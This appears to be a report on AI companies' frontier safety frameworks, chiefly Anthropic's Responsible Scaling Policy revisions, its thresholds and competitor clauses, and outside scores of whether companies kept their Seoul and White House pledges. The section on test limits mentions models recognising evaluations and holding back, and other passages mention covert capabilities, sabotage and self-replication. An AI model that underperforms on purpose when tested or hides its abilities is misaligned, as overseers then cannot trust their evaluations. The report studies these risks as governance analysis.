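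For now, Anthropic publishes its own arguments in Risk Reports, every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It sets out what the models can do, what protections they have and how much risk remains, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misaligned models into eight numbered claims, so critics can challenge them one at a time. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

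Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company grades itself against them. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower one simply because it cannot reach it. One goal, described in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), concerned jailbreaks for the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to become at least as good at finding these jailbreaks as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. In February it had moderate confidence that it would meet the goal by 1 January 2027. It declared the goal met on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

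Unlike most of the Seoul commitments, the goal was specific and had a date. But Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found in its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that the Roadmap and the Risk Reports both still relied largely on self-reporting.

### Who decides, and who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or deployment. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if a major reason for proceeding is that the company's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

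Anthropic promises to hold back a model only in certain competitive situations, all involving models past its threshold for automated research. If it alone has such a model, or soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

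Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the same threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete text and publishes a written opinion. The trust approves the reviewer and can also ask for a review at other times. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

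A company can also change its rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The board approves each change in consultation with the trust. Outsiders have no vote, but they can follow the changes in a log the company publishes.

### Known chemical and biological weapons in three frameworks

Suppose a new model seems able to guide a biology student through making a known virus. All three companies have a threshold for roughly this case but word it differently. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below are based on METR's quotations.

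| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production (CB-1 in system cards) | High | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, potentially catastrophic weapons | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Give "low to medium resourced actors" help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
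| Compared with | No stated baseline | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What follows | ASL-3 protections: classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties, security controls | Safeguards before release; security controls during development | Deployment safeguards and security for model weights |

Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Models improve in small steps, so if a company compared each new model with last year's, every one might add too little help to reach the threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by comparing new models with a fixed point in the past. Anthropic does so only for novel weapons, where the baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

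The companies also need different evidence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a person could do with the model, which an uplift trial can partly measure. METR reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in trials with novices, on automating pathogen acquisition, and on a public set of biology questions. OpenAI found that its o1-preview model could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and later that a version of its deep research tool without safeguards was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so the company also has to estimate how many people might try, how often they would succeed and how many people they would hurt, none of which a laboratory test can measure.

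Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a higher threshold. Anthropic's, called CB-2 in its system cards, covers a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons. The policy gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would let this team do work that would otherwise require hiring one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the weapon could be as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or one that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human help. A model that could make an already regulated pathogen this way would therefore be Critical for OpenAI, but the pathogen would not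 meet Anthropic's definition of a novel weapon.

### Twelve frameworks compared

In its December 2025 comparison, METR looked for nine elements in the twelve published frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
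| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | None |

Six frameworks had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had four and was the only one with no conditions for halting either deployment or development. The count shows only whether an element is present, so a firm promise counts the same as a loose intention. METR's entry for Anthropic describes version 2.2 of its policy, which had stronger conditions for stopping than the current version.

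Meta's framework has all nine elements, but its risk threshold is unusual. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to bring one about. If it would, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the company will stop development. Because of the word "uniquely", help that an attacker could get just as easily from another company's model might not count. The framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, leaving out automated research and loss of control.

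xAI relies much more than most on quantitative benchmarks, as does Magic. A score gives a clear line, and outsiders can see whether a model has crossed it. But xAI and Magic are also the only two companies that have capability thresholds and no stated intention to elicit a model's full abilities. A model could fall below the line because nobody tried hard enough. xAI further weakens its numbers by describing them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

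Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks cover a broader range of harms. Nvidia assesses risk by a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy, and its list includes large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. These harms are more familiar than an engineered pandemic, and a business customer may well care more about them, but they differ from the severe risks that the Seoul commitments were meant to address.

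### What a test cannot rule out

Most thresholds use words like "significantly" and "meaningful" without giving a figure, so experts with the same results can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. Failed tests are a deeper problem. Success proves that a model has an ability, but a model that has it may still fail because testers elicited it poorly or because the model recognised the test and held back. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

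This matters more as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Numerical thresholds still require judgement. Under its current policy, Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over at least three earlier generations of models. For this second test, automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. For example, if a normal year brings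 three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) described how close the result was. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from its figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. It believed, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The forecasts behind the decision are largely confidential, so the public cannot check them.

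Companies have several replies to these criticisms. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds provide flexibility while understanding of the risks is at an early stage. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, saying they might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, but the company still decides whether it has met that burden.

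A better answer is to act before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI did so with Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic likewise committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. A company that acts on suspicion depends less on perfect elicitation, but it will sometimes restrict a harmless model. It must also already have safeguards strong enough for the ability it suspects. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards meet this requirement for known weapons, but for novel ones it recommends more than it has promised to provide.

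### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

For most of 2026, Anthropic's difficult decision was whether its models had passed the threshold for novel weapons. The company revised that threshold on 26 May to reflect the danger more closely. In June it released Claude Mythos 5, which it treated as past the threshold for known weapons but short of the one for novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July.

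In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly. It held the judgement on novel weapons "with some uncertainty" and released the related general-access model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, questioned how up to date the evidence was. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher threshold was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic had introduced in May with Claude Opus 4.8. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

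That month, Anthropic likewise treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Its policy therefore required ASL-3 protections against help with known weapons, but did not require extending them to the wider set of uses that Anthropic associates with novel weapons.

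## How firmly do the frameworks bind the companies that write them?

The threshold for novel weapons that Anthropic applied in September was less than four months old. In February, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since 26 May the model has had to be able to substitute for scarce specialists, but the weapon need only be as destructive as COVID-19. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but fell short of the threshold. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the February wording, unless the weapons in question were less destructive than that wording required.

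Anthropic did not need any outsider to agree to the change, though its reason, that the new wording tracks the danger better, may well be right. A company can also loosen its framework without rewriting it, by interpreting a vague term in its own favor or by invoking a clause about its competitors.

### Discretion in the wording

OpenAI's framework leaves final decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the April 2025 version demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses. They found that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, and that it allows the chief executive to release models more dangerous than those it encourages OpenAI to release. Their title is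 accurate if a guarantee means that nobody at the company can waive the practice. OpenAI may still follow the framework closely, but an analysis of the text cannot show whether it does.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is much more precise but still leaves room for dispute. On 8 July, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress at its old pace. The policy also notes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the models Anthropic had a week later posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI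 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including American medical device regulation and the EU's AI Act, and rates the companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. For Rost, accountability requires someone who can observe a company's conduct, make the company justify it and impose consequences. Anthropic's Risk Reports and outside reviewers help with observation and justification, but consequences have to come from public embarrassment or from newer laws that hold companies to what they publish. Rost warns that the ratings are one analyst's judgement and that a sample of six cannot show why the commitments are weak.

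### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. The April 2025 version replaced the four-step scale with the High and Critical levels, and removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks. It also added a provision that OpenAI may adjust its requirements, which in practice means lowering them, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

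These conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards without saying so. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the minimum level of protection depends on how careful the competitor is. If the competitor is reckless, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still be more careful.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's commitments can also depend on other companies' actions, because its threshold includes the word "uniquely" and a model may not meet it once a rival has released an equally capable one.

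Anthropic's clauses are in Appendix A of its policy. Its promises to delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold apply only when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

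Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay if it has no clear lead and even one competitor is careless. Anthropic considered such a race likely enough to rewrite its policy around it, although it said in February that the situation had not yet arisen. Even where a promise to delay might apply, it depends on Anthropic having "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the necessary information.

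### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, even if it had to do so alone.

The policy always contained an exception, however. GovAI recounts that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a malicious developer racing ahead so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe, which AI itself could help to prevent. The second version, in 2024, made the exception much easier to invoke, requiring only that another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own protections,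 and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

Anthropic had also loosened the policy in smaller ways. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger protection, and began treating it as a reason for further testing. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but the timing in May is uncomfortable because a company has the strongest motive to judge a requirement too strict when it is close to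 having to meet it.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table draws on the policy and on GovAI's comparison with the earlier versions.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if risks were unacceptable, with an exception for competition | No general promise; delay in two competitive situations |
| Security against theft by states (SL4) | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | Recommendation for the whole industry |
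| Future safeguards | Requirements for two levels beyond current capabilities | Requirements for the next level only |
| Automated research | Two thresholds: replacing an entry-level researcher, then dramatic acceleration | One threshold: two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
| Case for safety at the automated research threshold | Anthropic would write an "affirmative case" at the lower threshold | "Strong argument" recommended for the whole industry |
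| Dangers covered | Included radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations under assessment | Sabotage added; radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations removed |
| Publications | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports, including some internal models; Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Competitors' better safeguards | No promise to match them | Significant effort to match them at similar cost |

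Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not lower any it already had. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy started from strong protections, which it could relax if competitors did not follow, while the new one starts from weaker protections, which it strengthens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both policies could in theory produce the same safeguards, but in practice Anthropic no longer has to justify doing less, and others have to persuade it to do more.

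### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic added that it might pause even where Appendix A did not require it to. The April revisions also clarified the automated research threshold and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, contained the new threshold for novel weapons.

Version 3.4, in July, tightened some rules and relaxed others. Anthropic must now say so if it redacts a public Risk Report, but it has to share the fully unredacted text with at least 200 employees rather than with all regular-clearance staff. It said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. Each report can also describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic expected would make thorough reports easier to write.

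### Would a lone pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly by pointing to a collective action problem, arguing that a company that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, also thought that some of the old requirements could not be met. Protecting model weights against the best-resourced states could have meant pausing for years, and GovAI reports that he considers RAND's highest security level currently impossible.

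A pause might still do good by alarming governments into acting. GovAI thought it would have been a credible signal and could have prompted collective action. Karnofsky expected the opposite under present political conditions, because there may be a long period in which a company can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such inconclusive evidence might look alarmist and help its competitors raise money.

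The disagreement is over how likely a pause is to prompt regulation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's next model would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If the company paused, less careful rivals would add two points instead, but any regulation the pause prompted would remove four. Pausing would then lower the total risk only if it had more than a one-in-four chance of prompting regulation. Karnofsky thinks the chance is low for now, though he accepts that a lone pause could be right in other circumstances. The argument is therefore stronger against promising in advance to pause than against ever pausing.

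His other argument is that removing the requirement to stop work should make it easier for a company to admit that a model is dangerous. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to stop, everyone there has a reason to find that it has not. Karnofsky said that he had felt this pressure, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements because of it.

Events since then modestly support this. In November Anthropic declared that it had met its automated research threshold, a declaration that might have been much harder to make if it had obliged the company to stop. But Anthropic made it almost four months after the date by which METR thought its models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner reported that the announcement came in an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such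 things whatever its safety policy requires.

### The cost to trust

The obvious objection is that a safety promise matters most when competitors are close and stopping is expensive, since a company needs no promise to do what is easy. If the company can drop the promise because of competition, the promise fails in the situation it was made for. Anthropic replies that keeping it would do no good in that situation. That may be correct, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it first benefited from making the promise.

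In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the old promises. He still considered them broken, because people had relied on them, and thought the breach would make coordination harder among AI companies and between companies and governments. In a second post on the new text, he called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic, while in the lead, did not meet the standards it recommends to everyone else, the experiment in voluntary self-governance would largely have failed. He also cited a commenter, aysja, who saw the argument about honesty as further evidence of that failure, because a company that cannot trust itself to measure its models accurately when a pause depends on the result is a poor judge of its own safety.

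The dispute continued into October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among several reasons to doubt the company. Calvin also cited Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which he said had no binding provisions on models used internally, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei answered with a list of choices that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including strict filters on biology questions and the delay of its Mythos model. These choices show that Anthropic will sometimes accept such losses for safety, but competitors can't tell from them what it will do next.

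GovAI's researchers first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They still thought that dropping the pause promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. This worried them less than it worried others because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and the exception had always made the promise conditional. They argued that if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an open change of policy, especially one that brought Risk Reports on internal models, a Roadmap with concrete goals and a promise to match competitors' better safeguards.

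GovAI also thought that Anthropic could have promised more regardless of what its competitors did. The company might have committed to minimum spending on its Roadmap goals, or required board approval to release models above a certain capability. GovAI argued that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for it.

GovAI was more worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, but it was doing so in response to the Hugging Face attack and was tightening its safeguards at the time.

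Anthropic has since become more cautious. It told investors that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering revising its policy again to preserve human control, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 30 November, nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

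## Have the companies kept their promises?

Openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, is different from ignoring one that is still in force. Ignored promises are hard to detect because most of what the companies promised happens internally, where outsiders cannot see it. The exception is promises to publish documents, since anyone can check whether a document exists.

### Who published a safety framework

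By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

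The six companies with no framework missed the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, and Nvidia probably did too. An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Nvidia among the companies without a framework and describes xAI's as a draft. That copy still includes OpenAI's first framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, so it dates from around the time of the summit. Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax had signed only days before the deadline, which might excuse a delay of a few weeks. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had almost nine months to meet it.

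In June 2026, two years after signing the Seoul commitments, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public cannot see, but it promised in Seoul to publish one.

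A published framework can also omit things the company promised to include. Cohere's omits conditions for holding back a model. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere does explain why it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI. It considers research on the likelihood of these dangers too immature.

After writing their safety frameworks, companies have to implement them. The Future of Life Institute lists those of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status is based on its own survey response.

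### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept the eight White House commitments of 2023. They scored each of the 16 signatories on their 30 indicators, using only information the companies had made public by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Ambiguous wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

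The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The two extra months hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's business practices better. If so, the gap is not evidence that signing changed anyone's behaviour. One July signatory, Inflection, scored only 37%, the same as Adobe and Palantir, which signed in September.

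Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but the individual scores they report are consistent with 17%.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

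Companies averaged 34% on the commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws, and eight scored zero. They scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they make no models that produce either. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had public evidence of sharing information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

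A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so privately. A score can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company was also doing something that worked against those steps. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

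The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for instance six months after making a promise, what they have done to keep it and whether they changed anything because of it.

### Frameworks compared with aviation and nuclear power

Stelling and her colleagues, then all at the non-profit SaferAI, examined how much the frameworks commit companies to in the first place. They scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

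These scores cover only what the companies' documents contain, so they do not mean that Anthropic kept a third of its promises. A company could do well by promising a great deal and doing none of it. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard that older industries took decades to develop, and they marked companies down for phrases such as "may consider". They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the general promise to pause. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

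Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. In Seoul, the companies had promised thresholds that someone could assess a model against. A company with a vague threshold has arguably kept that promise badly, and has also made it harder to tell whether it has broken its other promises.

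Almost all the companies scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. Seven of the 12 gave internal auditors no role, and only Anthropic gave a detailed description of an executive responsible for risk.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Companies often defend vague frameworks by saying that the science is young, but that excuse is weakest for governance, because appointing a risk officer or giving auditors a role does not depend on new science.

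### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades what companies do as well as what they write. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

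Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score slipped from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is large enough to take seriously, although the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and xAI did not answer the survey this time.

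The reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, citing its detailed definitions and provisions for outside review. But they criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

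Whether these retreats count as broken promises depends on what each company promised. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or just wants to do less.

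The index also grades companies on things they never promised to do. It assesses whether they have a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company got more than a D+ in that area. One indicator is whether anyone at the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could keep all its promises and still get a poor grade. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments.

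### Disputes over single promises

The clearest case is against xAI. In its framework, xAI promises to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card). The framework was still a draft then, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's capability thresholds. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August. The draft was all xAI had produced by the Seoul deadline, though the company could argue that a draft isn't binding.

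Critics made a similar complaint about Google in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing the model card. Google defended the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing such a report, so Google did not miss a deadline under either.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Under the Seoul commitments, a company must assess a model before deploying it and consider outside evaluations where appropriate. Critics could say that OpenAI had deployed the model once its staff were using it widely, and OpenAI could reply that deployment means release to customers. No other company in the index disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may deserve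 the same criticism but are less exposed to it.

Promises to share information are even harder to check. OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to report serious incidents to any outside body. It can still share information without such a policy, and Wang and colleagues had credited it for its agreement with the US institute. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had exchanged such information, but did not say which companies had shared what.

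The disputes of 2026 over Anthropic's automated research threshold and OpenAI's embedded evaluators were about judgement more than plain breaches.

### Where the measures agree

The table combines four sets of results. The third column shows how many of METR's nine elements each framework contains, and the last shows the Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks alone.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Elements present, out of 9 (METR) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) |
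|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 9 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Microsoft | 73% | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 5 | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 4 | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 6 | 16% | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not a signatory | No framework | No framework | D- |
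| Mistral | Not a signatory | No framework | No framework | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on every measure, and companies with thin frameworks or none do badly. The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. They all rely mainly on what companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and much of the evidence for them from SaferAI, where Stelling and her colleagues did their work.

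The assessments differ where they measure different things. Microsoft's framework has all nine of METR's elements, but Stelling and colleagues, who also assessed how detailed each commitment was, gave it only 18%. They ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked Google DeepMind above Meta.

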